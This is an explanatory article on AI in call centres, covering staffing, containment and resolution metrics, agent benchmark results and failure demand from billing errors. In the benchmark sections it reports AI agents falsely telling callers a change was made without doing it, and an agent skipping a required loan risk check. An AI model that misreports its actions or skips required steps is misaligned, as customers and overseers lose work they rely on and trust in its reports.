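# AI in call centres: what it can resolve, what it saves and what happens to jobs

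## What call centres do and where AI enters

A call centre brings together staff, computers and telephone lines so that an organisation can serve people at a distance. Banks, airlines, shops, utilities and tax offices run their own or hire an outsourcing provider, a firm that runs call centres for other companies, often from another country. Inbound centres take calls from customers, while outbound centres call people, mostly to sell or to carry out surveys. Many centres now also answer email, chat and text messages, so the industry now mostly calls them "contact centres". In inbound work, some AI systems deal with customers directly, some help the staff who do, and others sort and check calls in the background. How much difference these systems make depends on what it takes to solve a customer's problem.

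The closest official count of American call-centre workers is the number of customer service representatives, who held 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Their median pay was $44,770 a year, or $21.53 an hour, against $24.51 an hour for all occupations. Not all of them work in call centres. Retailers employ 15% of them, some on the shop floor, and insurers employ 12%. Business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres, employ 8% and pay less, a median of $17.68 an hour. That share understates call-centre work because a bank's own call centre counts as part of the bank. Recruits usually get two to four weeks of training. The Bureau expects the occupation to shrink by about 5% by 2035.

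### The path of a call

Someone who rings the postal service about a parcel that has not arrived first hears a recorded menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response (IVR). The caller presses keys or speaks a few words, then types in the tracking number. The software reads out the parcel's status from a database, and many calls end there.

If the caller wants a person, the menu passes the call to an automatic call distributor, a switch that matches callers to free workers by language, subject and skill. When no suitable worker is free, callers wait in a queue, and some give up. Once a worker answers, the customer's record may open on screen, because the system has matched the telephone number to an account. After the customer hangs up, the worker may still have notes to write or an order to process, and this work counts towards the call's handling time. *Telephone Call Centers*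 (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003), a standard tutorial on the subject, follows a call through these stages and adds another, in which people whose problem was not solved ring again.

A first-line worker who cannot settle the matter transfers the call to a specialist. At the US Postal Service, claims and accounting questions go to separate centres. Other requests go to a back office, whose staff do not talk to customers but can investigate or correct something. In *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), the USPS Office of Inspector General listed cases needing follow-up by a group outside the call centre among the four most common types of call, which together made up 86% of the total between October 2020 and May 2021. The call about the missing parcel may well lead to such a case, because a call-centre worker can open a case but somebody else has to look for the parcel. The call is also an example of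 failure demand, which is contact that arises only because the organisation failed to do something or did it wrong.

### From calls to staff

Wages dominate the economics of all this. Gans and colleagues put staff costs at 60–70% of a typical centre's operating expenses, so managers work out how many people they need for each half-hour of the day. The starting point is the offered load, the amount of work that arrives per unit of time:

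offered load = calls arriving per unit of time × average handling time

In an example that Gans and colleagues use, 2,850 one-minute calls arrive every half-hour. One worker supplies 30 minutes of work in that time, so the load equals 95 constantly busy workers. Ninety-five workers are not enough because calls arrive at random, and a centre with no slack never clears the queue that a busy spell leaves behind. The centre in the example therefore puts 100 people on the telephones, who are busy 95% of the time.

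The five extra people shorten waits considerably. Under Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, about half the callers in this example have to wait, and the average wait is about six seconds. With 96 workers instead of 100, the average wait would rise to more than 50 seconds if the same pace held all day. The formula leaves out people who hang up, so the real queue would be shorter, but only because some callers gave up. The number of extra workers needed grows only with the square root of the workload, a rule set out in *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes with application to call center* (2008). A centre with four times the work needs only about twice as many extra workers, which is one reason large centres run more cheaply than small ones.

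AI can reduce the number of calls that reach workers by settling requests on its own, and it can reduce handling time by helping workers find answers or write up notes. If software took half the calls in the example and the rest still lasted a minute, the centre would need about 51 people. Handling time is unlikely to stay the same, though, because software tends to take the short, easy calls first.

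### What call centres measure

Four measures recur in almost every claim about automation.

- The *containment rate* is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved.
- The *resolution rate* is the share of contacts after which the customer's problem is solved. Where this happens on the first attempt, the trade speaks of first-contact resolution, or "one and done".
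- A *repeat contact* is a further contact about the same problem, usually within a fixed number of days.
- *Cost per contact* is the cost of handling contacts divided by their number.

The Postal Service's figures illustrate the last of these. In the 2020 financial year, its call-centre workers cost about $0.79 a minute in pay and benefits. They spent an average of seven minutes and 27 seconds on a parcel-tracking call, so each call cost about $5.91. The inspector general treated a call that stayed in the menu as adding no cost.

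Suppose a customer rings on Monday about a parcel that never came. The menu software reads out "delivered" from the database, and the customer hangs up. No worker took the call, so it counts as contained. On Wednesday the customer rings again and reaches a worker, who opens a search that finds the parcel. The records show two contacts, a containment rate of 50% and an average cost of just under $3 a contact, half the cost of a worker's call. But the organisation has paid $5.91 to solve one problem, the same as if a worker had answered on Monday, and the customer has waited two extra days.

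Whether Monday's call counts as a failure depends on the counting rule. *What is chatbot containment rate*, a guide from Decagon, which sells AI agents, describes a loose rule that counts any session as contained if the customer never asked for a person, and a stricter one that excludes sessions followed by a new contact on the same issue within 24 hours. Even the stricter rule would count Monday's call as contained, because the customer waited until Wednesday to get back in touch.

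The US Postal Service reported that its phone menu contained 78% of calls in the first eight months of its 2021 financial year, close to its target of 80%. The USPS Office of Inspector General judged the figure overstated because it included everyone who hung up before reaching a worker. The Postal Service could not distinguish callers who had heard what they needed from those who had lost patience. In its survey of menu users for the previous year, nearly four in ten said the system had not resolved their issue. Survey respondents may differ from other callers, so the two figures cannot be combined into a resolution rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a system that resolves four calls in five.

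Containment also varied widely with the kind of request. It was 90% for finding a post office, 72% for tracking a parcel, 56% for a change of address and often below 5% for matters that needed specialist knowledge. The 93% rate for "general inquiries" may be inflated, because the system put every call in that category at the start and presumably counted callers who hung up before choosing anything as successes. A low rate can be a good sign, since sending a claims question straight to the claims centre lowers containment but serves the customer better.

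Other organisations define their measures differently. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, an account of AI agents at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) use a "self-service rate", the share of support needs resolved through automated channels without a person. In principle, this requires resolution as well as containment. They also point out that a company can usually raise customers' satisfaction with its AI agent by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to people at once. Doing so lowers the self-service rate, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

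Public bodies have been slow to measure outcomes. The inspector general for the IRS, the US tax authority, noted that the agency was only then developing a measure of calls in which a worker resolves the issue at first contact (TIGTA, 2025). The Taxpayer Advocate Service, in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, then asked for a measure of whether the agency's chatbots and voicebots resolve taxpayers' issues. The IRS replied that its surveys already ask users if the bot helped. The Advocate considered this insufficient because a satisfaction survey does not show why an interaction failed.

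### From menus to language models

Automation in call centres long predates the current wave of AI. The Bell System, then the main American telephone company, introduced push-button telephones in 1963. Each key sends a distinct pair of tones that a computer can recognise. Within a year, IBM was selling equipment that let a mainframe answer in a recorded voice. The Postal Service installed its first phone menu in 1996. By 2003, according to Gans and colleagues, customers of many banks completed roughly 80% of their calls without a worker, mostly for tasks such as checking a balance or moving money between accounts. A claim that a company has automated 80% of its contacts is therefore less novel than it sounds, and its significance depends on which contacts were automated.

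Chatbots applied the same logic to text. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, described the simpler kind as rule-based in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). These programs either offer a fixed set of options or look for keywords, then return an answer that somebody wrote in advance. They are predictable, but useless to a customer whose problem is not on the list or who does not use the right keyword. The regulator had received complaints from people who got stuck in repetitive exchanges and could not find a way to reach a person.

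With large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language, customers no longer need to use the right word. They can describe the problem freely, change the subject halfway through or answer a follow-up question. *Automating Call Centers with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a buyer whose new refrigerator is not broken but came without its freezer flap, a distinction that few menus allow for.

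The larger change came when developers connected the models to company systems. An AI agent can call "tools", small programs that look something up or carry out an action such as reissuing a bank card. Gupta and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of steps beforehand. An agent's language model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes, fails or needs more from the customer. Nubank's agent for undelivered cards, for example, works from written procedures originally meant for staff. It fetches the delivery data, asks questions that depend on the type of address and offers a new card if the original does not arrive.

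An AI agent that can choose its next step can also skip a required one. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a loan without the required risk assessment. The customer gets the loan, but the lender has broken its own rules. The paper's remedy brings back part of the old decision tree. A separate program keeps track of the procedure and gives the language model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step. Nubank leaves more of the sequence to the model but adds compulsory compliance checks. In many systems, the menu's fixed paths remain, but the customer no longer sees them.

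### Three uses of AI

The word "AI" in a company's announcement can refer to any of three kinds of software, with different consequences for customers and staff.

An *AI agent* deals with the customer. It replaces the menu and, when it succeeds, the first-line worker. Otherwise, it should pass the contact to a person, which is called escalation.

An *assistance tool* helps a call-centre worker, who stays in charge of the conversation. It may transcribe the call as it happens, find the relevant help article, suggest a reply or draft the notes afterwards. The customer may never know that the worker is using it.

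The remaining software works out what a caller wants so that the call reaches the right queue, labels the outcome, writes summaries for managers, and checks whether the worker followed procedure. Supervisors used to check this by listening to a small random sample of calls, but software can check all of them.

The background work of checking and labelling calls attracts little attention, but its errors can affect everything else. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, tested 22 models on data from Dialpad, the business-telephone company where they work. The strongest, with no training on the particular tasks, correctly answered 86–88% of yes-or-no questions about whether a call met a quality standard or whether the worker had carried out a step such as verifying the caller's identity. When the task was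 to label a call's outcome from 30 options, including "issue resolved" and "transferred", the best model agreed with the reference label in only 55% of calls. Some of the errors may be between similar labels, but a company that calculated its resolution rate from labels of this quality would get only a rough figure.

The same tests exposed a weakness in routing. Nine of the models were "decision models", a cheaper type that picks from a fixed list of answers and attaches a probability to each. Several were very good at recognising requests that were on the list. When a request matched nothing on it, eight of the nine detected this only 6–27% of the time, and otherwise assigned the customer to a category that did not fit. The ninth detected it 87% of the time, about as often as the best general language models. Laskar and colleagues suggest accepting a decision model's answer when its probability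 is high and sending the other requests to a stronger model. In one case this would raise accuracy on the accepted requests from 79% to 97%. Most of the remaining high-probability mistakes were on requests that belonged to no category.

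## Routine requests: how an AI system resolves them and how reliably

Returning an online purchase is a typical routine request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in an imaginary online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a few pages of customer service rules. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange the pet bed and office chair in the same order for the cheapest versions available.

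### A return, step by step

The system first has to work out what the customer said. This is easy in a chat, where the customer types the words. On the phone, one common design uses three programs in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads it aloud. Newer "audio-native" models take in and produce sound directly. Both designs can get words wrong when the line is poor or the accent is unfamiliar, and both have to distinguish an answer from a cough or a remark to someone else in the room.

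The AI agent then identifies the customer by finding their account. The shop's rules require it to search by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer offers an account number. If one letter of the email address is wrong, the search finds nothing and the agent cannot continue. Matching the wrong account is worse because it would show one customer another's orders.

The AI agent then needs the rule on returns. This shop has so few rules that the developers put all of them into the model's instructions. A company with hundreds of policy documents may have to let the AI agent search them, and the agent may find the wrong document, or only one of the two it needs.

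Once the account is open, a tool fetches the order's items, prices, payment method and status. The AI agent has no other information about the parcel. If Davis already had the bottle but the order's status was still "processed", the AI agent would have to refuse the return, because the rules allow returns only for orders marked "delivered".

Davis's order has the right status, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. A good AI agent checks this before it changes anything. It tells her that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64, and lets her choose. In a similar case, an AI agent built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, processed one exchange straight away. That used up the order's only exchange, so the customer could not swap the second item.

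The harm a mistake like this can do depends partly on what the software itself checks. The shop's exchange tool rejects orders that have not arrived and order numbers that do not exist, whatever the language model has concluded. An imaginary airline in the same set of tests has fewer safeguards. Its rules forbid changes to basic economy flights, but its booking software would accept them, so a forbidden change is prevented only if the AI agent applies the rules correctly.

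Before it acts, the AI agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. The refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The AI agent then calls the return tool with the order number, the item and the payment method. The order's status changes to "return requested", and the customer gets an email about how to send the bottle back. Somebody still has to receive the bottle and release the money, so a return can go wrong after the AI agent has finished.

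Finally, the AI agent must tell the customer accurately what it has done. In later tests over the phone, described in *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found an AI agent that told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. A real customer would hang up satisfied, the call would count as contained, and nobody would notice the mistake until the next parcel went to the old address.

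### Four conditions

Davis's return can go through without a person because four conditions hold.

- The record is correct. The AI agent sees only what the database holds, so a wrong status or a missing payment leads to a wrong answer, however good the model is.
- A written rule covers the case. Without one, the AI agent has to guess, or make an exception that nobody authorised.
- The system may make the change itself. An AI agent that can read the order but not open a return can only explain the policy and pass the customer on.
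- The company can undo a mistake. Some cases will go wrong, and a return label sent in error costs little, while money paid into a stranger's account may be gone.

Six common requests meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Request | Is the record reliable? | Is there a clear rule? | What must the system be able to do? | Can the company undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | As reliable as the courier's scans | Hardly needs one | Read the order | Nothing to undo |
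| Password reset | If the email address or phone number on file is current | Yes | Send a reset link | Not if a fraudster gets in |
| Appointment change | If all bookings go through one calendar | Usually | Change the calendar | Yes, unless someone takes the old slot |
| Return | If the order's status is up to date | Yes, for most goods | Open a return | Yes, until the refund is out |
| Cancellation | Usually | Simple for a shop order, complicated for a flight | Cancel and refund | Often not at the old price |
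| Plan change | If the account shows every discount and contract term | Several rules that interact | Change the contract and the billing | Not if the old tariff has closed |

Order status requests are the easiest to resolve because the AI agent only has to read the record. Its answer is only as accurate as that record, as in the case of the customer with the missing parcel. A password reset is just as simple to carry out, but a reset for the wrong person gives them access to the account. Almost all of the difficulty is in identifying the customer.

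Cancellations vary the most. In the imaginary shop, a customer can cancel any pending order by confirming that it was a mistake or that they no longer need it. The imaginary airline accepts any cancellation made within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline itself cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason it covers. Once a passenger has flown part of the trip, the AI agent has to pass the case to a person. The same request can therefore be routine for one customer but not for another.

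A survey of 497 customers by Gartner (2023), a research and advisory firm, fits this pattern. It ran from December 2022 to February 2023, before most companies had connected language models to their systems. Among customers who had used a chatbot at some stage, 58% of those making a return or cancellation got their issue resolved, but only 17% of those with a billing dispute did. A billing dispute usually starts because the customer thinks the record is wrong, so it tends to fail the first condition. Customers were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute, so they did little to sort the requests themselves. The resolution rates are weak evidence of how well the chatbots worked, because a person may have settled the matter later and Gartner's announcement does not give the number of customers behind each rate.

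Companies can also misjudge the share of routine requests. In *When AI voice agents struggle*, McKinsey, a consultancy that advises on such projects, considers AI agents clearly faster for order tracking and password resets. It also describes a healthcare organisation whose supplier promised to automate 80–90% of customer service interactions within 24 months. The supplier had planned for common requests but neglected unusual cases, compliance rules and the limits of the back-office systems. The system could not cope with callers who had several problems at once and were often upset. McKinsey advises giving the AI agent access to the billing and order systems, including permission to change records, before automating.

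### How the τ-bench tests work

Davis's return is one of 115 retail tasks in τ-bench (tau-bench). Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, developed the test and several successors. It has a commercial interest in the subject, but the tests are public, and other researchers use them, including a team at Google DeepMind.

In each task, one language model plays the customer, following instructions that the AI agent cannot see. The AI agent has the company's rules and a set of tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only outcome that the rules and the customer's wishes allow. To pass in Davis's case, the AI agent must process the bottle's return with the refund going to the right card, make no other changes to the database, and tell her both sums. A friendly tone does not affect the score. However, an AI agent that processed the return without asking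 for a yes would also pass, even though it had broken the shop's rules.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures. In just over half, it gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it chose the wrong action, and in most of the others it did only part of what the customer asked.

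The researchers also deleted the rules from GPT-4o's instructions to see how much it relied on them. Its score fell by only about four percentage points in retail, but from 33% to 11% in the airline tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a model can often guess them, but it can't guess an airline's baggage allowance for silver members in basic economy. A good score on simple returns is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent will follow a company's more unusual rules.

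In June 2025 Sierra released τ²-bench, which added problems set at a mobile phone company. In some of them, the AI agent has to talk the customer through a step such as checking a SIM card or switching on mobile data. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success rates at the time were 18–25 points lower when the AI agent had to guide a customer than when it could do everything itself.

Scores have risen a great deal since. *XYEval*, the Google DeepMind study (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found success rates of 86–91% for five recent models on τ²-bench across retail, airline and telecoms. Sierra has corrected many of the test's tasks that originally had a wrong or ambiguous answer, which may explain part of the rise.

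### Eight in a row

A success rate of 90% leaves open whether an AI agent handles the same request reliably. To measure this, Yao and colleagues run every task several times and report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass^k = p^k

An AI agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts.

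The 43% applies if all tasks are equally hard, which is the worst case for an average of 90%. If nine tasks in ten always succeeded and the tenth always failed, the average would still be 90%, but the chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would also be 90%. Real results fall somewhere between these extremes. GPT-4o averaged 61% in retail, which would give only a 2% chance of eight in a row if all tasks were equally hard. The measured figure was just under 25%, so its failures must have clustered on certain tasks.

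An AI agent with a 90% success rate gets 1,000 out of 10,000 requests wrong, whether the failures cluster in certain kinds of request or are scattered across otherwise easy ones. Clustered failures are far easier for a company to deal with, because it can find the troublesome kinds of request in testing and send them straight to a person. If failures are scattered, the company has to catch each one afterwards, for example with a program that compares what the AI agent told the customer with what changed in the database.

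The success rate on plain returns should be higher than these scores, because many of the test's tasks are deliberately difficult, with customers who combine several requests, as Davis did, or change their minds halfway through. In the 2024 results, the success rate fell as the number of required database changes rose.

### Misleading customers and scattered rules

Real customers do not always ask for what they need. Wu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to install a louder car stereo when the problem is a rattling engine. They rewrote the τ²-bench tasks so that the simulated customer confidently suggested a wrong remedy, such as an upgrade to business class, but left the correct solution unchanged.

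All five models did worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell least, from 89% to 79%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 86% to 54%. The researchers had told the simulated customer to give way if the AI agent objected, so a polite correction would have been enough. Success fell further when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. Adding a general warning about misguided suggestions to the models' instructions recovered only part of the loss. So even when a request meets all four conditions, the AI agent may do what the customer asks, within the rules, without solving the problem.

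AI agents have even more trouble when the rules are scattered across many documents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes a fictional bank whose policies and product information fill 698 documents. When a customer disputes a card payment, the agent may have to piece the policy together from several of them. It then has to block the card, register the dispute and provisionally credit the customer in the right order. Some of the tools are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page does not learn that the tool exists.

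The best model at the launch completed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, the figure rose only to 40%, so finding the rule was just part of the problem. Working out what several rules meant together, and then carrying out the steps, was harder. By late 2026 the best model had reached 51%, with two others within a point of it, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. This is a large improvement in less than a year, but the best model still fails about half the tasks, compared with roughly one in ten in the simpler settings. A written rule covers each of these banking cases, so the second condition should also require that the rule be easy to find and apply.

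Slow answers are also a problem, because a customer on the phone will not wait in silence while the software reads policy documents. In Sierra's tests, some models took nine times as long as others to reach a similar score.

### On the phone

For τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues turned 278 of the text tasks into phone calls, with a synthetic voice playing the caller. In the first results, from early 2026, audio-native models completed 31–51% of the tasks on a clean line and 26–38% under realistic conditions, which included street noise, a compressed phone line, gaps in the connection and interruptions. A strong text model completed 85% of the same tasks.

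Those scores are already out of date. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026, which Sierra attributes to voice models that reason before they answer. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the test itself in June, every voice model scored below 53%. By November the best model, Phonic 1, had reached 80% on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 had reached 72%.

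Scores depend heavily on who runs the test and how. An earlier xAI model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, scored 67% with Sierra and 52% with Artificial Analysis. It averaged 75% in *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), which used a smaller set of tasks in six languages. Only scores from the same tester are comparable, and on that basis the best voice model improved from 52% to 80% between June and November.

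For the early τ-Voice results, two reviewers examined 91 failed calls on tasks that AI agents had completed in text or on a clean line. They attributed 77 of the failures to the AI agent, including 29 caused by faulty reasoning, 26 by wrong transcription and 12 by made-up information. Identifying callers was the biggest obstacle. The AI agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and the call could not proceed without them.

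Accents made this worse for some callers than for others. On the retail tasks, unfamiliar accents lowered the score of one provider's model by 18 points and another's by only one. The accents were synthetic and newer versions of the models exist, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But a company that tests its phone system with only one kind of voice may not find out which customers can't use it.

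In the multilingual tests, AI agents did almost as well in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but much worse in Korean and Mandarin. The OpenAI and Google models found the customer's record in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls. Korean and Chinese speakers put the family name first, and the agents often entered the two parts of the name in the wrong order. This is partly a problem of database design, and a company could avoid some of these errors by looking customers up in another way. On telecoms tasks, Korean calls went slightly better when callers identified themselves by phone number instead of name and date of birth, but Mandarin calls went worse.

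Grok completed the most tasks in every language, but its calls lasted almost 25 minutes on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the other models. Because the callers were simulated and never lost patience, the completion rate doesn't show how many real customers might hang up before getting their refund.

Results with human callers look better, at least on easier requests. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants talked to two unnamed voice models in turn and chose the one they preferred. Fifteen of the scenarios required the model to carry out an action, such as placing a takeaway order or booking a dental appointment, and the best model completed 95% of these calls correctly. The difficulty of the request seems to matter more than whether the voice is human. By November, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live had succeeded in 93% of such calls but in only 30%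 of the τ-Voice tasks.

Callers were poor judges of whether a model had completed their request. In the August results, they most liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which answered in under a second but completed only 75% of the requests. Some slower, less popular competitors completed around 90%. Artificial Analysis found that a conversation could sound as though the model had completed the request even when the final action had failed. Customers surveyed at the end of such a call would report being satisfied even though their appointment had not been booked.

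## Billing mistakes and other errors the organisation has made

A call about a wrong bill is failure demand, meaning contact that happens only because something went wrong earlier. A second call from a customer whose appointment an AI agent failed to book is also failure demand. In *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, the management consultant John Seddon (2009) distinguishes failure demand from value demand, the contact an organisation exists to handle, such as an order, an insurance claim or the first report of a leaking pipe. A wrong bill is harder to settle than a return because the customer is asking the organisation to correct its own records.

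### Failure demand and value demand

Seddon traces the idea to the mid-1980s and Dec Direct, a company that sold computer equipment by phone. Its manager wanted more revenue, and another adviser had suggested paying staff a bonus for large sales. Seddon proposed finding out why customers rang, and spent three days listening to calls. In about half of them, something had gone wrong. The company had sent a red item instead of a green one, a part did not fit, or the customer could not understand the bill.

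Seddon classes a call as failure demand according to why the customer got in touch, however well the worker deals with it. If someone rings the council to ask what has happened to a planning application, the call is failure demand even if the answer is quick and accurate, because a better-run service would have made the call unnecessary.

His best-known example comes from council housing. The Open University's online course *Capacity and demand management* describes how Seddon's team sorted 1,200 calls to a council's housing line, mostly from tenants who needed repairs. Calls such as "I need a plumber" were value demand, but 80% of the total were failure demand, from tenants who were still waiting or whose repair had not worked.

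The causes lay with the repair crews. They often arrived when the tenant was out, could not finish in one visit, and took a long time to come back. Cost controls limited their spare parts, jobs needed several sign-offs, and the schedule left no room for changes. The council then gave crews more control over their work, so they could ring the tenant beforehand, ask what the job needed and have parts delivered quickly. According to the Open University, service improved greatly and calls fell, though it gives no figures for either. Seddon's team, which did the sorting, also sells the method that the study supports. Still, all of these changes were made outside the call centre. A chatbot could have told tenants when the plumber was coming, but it could not have made sure the plumber had the right part.

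### How much contact is failure demand?

The UK tax authority, HMRC, classed 72% of its calls in 2023–24 as failure demand, up from 65% in 2018–19, according to *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending.

HMRC's 72% figure covers more than its own mistakes. Its definition includes delays, errors and poor processes, but also people who want reassurance, people who expected a reply sooner than HMRC had promised, and people who incurred a penalty through their own error. HMRC knows that at least 13% of all calls come from people chasing progress. It has not counted calls from the other causes and does not know how much time or money they take up.

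Failure demand may have risen from 65% to 72% of calls without more going wrong. Suppose 65 of every 100 calls are failure demand. If online services absorb ten of the other 35, failure demand makes up 65 of the remaining 90, or 72%. HMRC expects the share to keep rising as simple queries move online. The number of failure calls would be a better guide to how much is going wrong than their share. *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that HMRC received 29.1 million calls in 2025–26, down from 33.5 million the year before. That total alone doesn't show which kind of call fell.

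HMRC separately estimates that callers could have dealt with 66% of their calls online. The two shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% of calls must have been about problems that HMRC both classed as failure demand and thought its website could handle. For some of these callers, the website would only show the delay. Someone waiting for a refund can check its progress online, which saves HMRC a call but does not speed up the refund.

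The British government also tried to measure failure demand in local councils, under the name "avoidable contact". The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's official record, *NI 014*, describes the indicator in two inconsistent ways. Its title refers to the proportion of contacts that are of low or no value to the customer, while its summary refers to the number of contacts compared with the number of resolved requests. If resolving 100 requests took 150 contacts, 50 of which were of no value, the title's measure would be 33% and the summary's 150%.

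Seddon thought the exercise was misguided. The guidance gave councils examples instead of a definition, which left room for arguments about what to include. One county council reported a share of just 15%, and Seddon found that its managers had counted failure calls as value demand. Managers elsewhere had staff tell customers not to call back. Seddon has a commercial interest, since his firm sells a rival approach, but people do both of these things when a low number makes them look good.

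Consultants' own estimates of failure demand tend to be high. Seddon gives 20–60% for financial services, up to 80% for utilities and 80–90% for councils and police forces, but doesn't publish the counts behind these figures. The Open University mentions a police force where 100 non-urgent calls led to about 60 unnecessary further contacts. Those would be 38% of the 160 contacts, well below Seddon's range for police forces unless many of the original 100 calls were failure demand too. *Escaping the doom loop in contact center operations*, from the consultancy Bain & Company, puts "bad or avoidable" calls at 50–70% for retail banks, but this includes calls that customers could have settled through a cheaper channel.

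Call centres report less failure demand than consultants do, averaging 31% of contacts in an Australian industry survey cited in CX Central's *Failure Demand in Contact Centres*. The call centres may be undercounting, as the county council did, or consultants may mostly see organisations in trouble. The common claim that around half of all contact is failure demand therefore rests on consultants' experience with their clients, and no one has measured an average across industries.

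### A wrong bill, step by step

Suppose a customer moves from a $60 phone plan to a $40 one. The sales department records the change, but the billing system never receives it. The customer pays the first two bills without looking, notices the third, and holds back the payment until somebody explains it. The billing system adds a $10 late fee and sets a debt flag, a mark that tells other departments the account is in arrears. Worried about losing the line, the customer then pays everything. The company now owes:

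3 × $20 + $10 = $70

An AI agent can give a customer the wrong answer when the billing record it relies on is wrong. For example, a customer asks why a bill was so high, and the agent finds a $60 plan, a $60 charge, one late payment and a $10 fee. The entries are consistent, so the agent explains the bill and the call ends without the mistake being found. The call counts as contained, and it may also count as resolved if that label depends on whether the agent answered the question. This may help explain why only 17% of chatbot users with a billing dispute in Gartner's survey got it resolved.

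Fully correcting this bill takes six steps, and most of them fail at least one of the four conditions for a routine request.

| Step | Condition it breaks | What would also stop a new call-centre worker |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the sales and billing records conflict | Correct record | Can see only the billing record |
| Decide which record is right | Clear rule | Nothing in writing about which system to trust |
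| Correct the plan and credit $70 | Permission | A credit limit of, say, $25 |
| Clear the debt flag | Permission, and a way to undo mistakes if a debt collector already has the case | The flag belongs to the collections department |
| Mend the link between sales and billing | Permission | The link belongs to the IT department, which may not know it is broken |
| Check the next bill | None, but the bill arrives weeks after the conversation | Nobody has the job of checking |

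A customer who calls about a billing error is unlikely to identify the cause, such as a mismatch between two databases. Patients tend to say that the bill doesn't look right or that they thought their insurance covered it, according to a HealthLeaders article by Florian Otto, the chief executive of Cedar, which has a commercial interest in AI for hospital billing. At one health system, Cedar sorted billing calls into 71 types of inquiry, with 61 groups of causes and 99 kinds of remedy. Whoever takes such a call has to work out the cause from a vague complaint, often on an account with several bills.

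It is easy to misread even a clear complaint. Calkins (2025), in *Brands in the News*, describes buying his son a gift card from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The company charged his credit card, but the gift card never arrived. When his son wrote to ask about it, customer service said it was sorry to hear that the redemption link was not working, which is a common problem but not the one he had reported. It also asked for the gift card number, which he could not have known without receiving the card.

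Deciding which record is right takes more judgement. In this example the sales record is more likely to be right, but the customer might have cancelled the change the next day, or might not have qualified for the $40 plan. An order confirmation or a recording of the sales call could settle it. Current language models are unreliable at weighing such evidence against the company's rules, as the fictional bank's tasks in τ³-Bench showed.

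Calculating the credit is simple arithmetic. But if the customer is owed $70 and the AI agent or the worker can grant only $25, they can either pass the case on or grant $25 and close it, which leaves the customer $45 short. Many people would take the $25 and assume the matter was settled.

The order of the steps also matters. If the credit goes through but nobody corrects the plan, the next bill is again $20 too high. If somebody clears the debt flag before reversing the late fee, an overnight program that looks for unpaid fees may restore the flag. The customer then hears from collections about a debt that customer service has already apologised for. In some cases the law sets a deadline for the correction, but the deadline does not determine which department acts first.

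Repairing the link matters most for other customers, although it does nothing for this one, whose plan is now correct. Suppose 5,000 customers change their plan each month and the link loses 1% of the changes. That produces 50 wrong bills a month, and 150 contacts if each bill takes three to sort out. An AI agent that resolved every case at the first contact would reduce the total to 50, while a working link would prevent all 150.

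### Limits of the AI and limits of the organisation

A call-centre worker in their second week, with the same screens and the same $25 limit, would get stuck at almost the same points. Only noticing the conflict and judging the evidence depend much on how capable the AI agent is, and even then it needs to see both records. The other steps depend on access, authority and ownership, which the company has decided for its staff and its software. An experienced worker may do better, but often because they know somebody in billing who will fix the error.

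These faults are common where two departments deal with the same person. Seddon describes people in Britain who claim housing benefit, which helps with rent. Their council tax should change as a result, and the benefits staff tell them it will. If the council does not sort out both together, the tax office keeps chasing the old amount and the claimant rings to ask why. Benefit offices also ask people for documents they have already brought in, because staff lose track of some papers after scanning them and splitting up the work. Each department may still be meeting its own targets.

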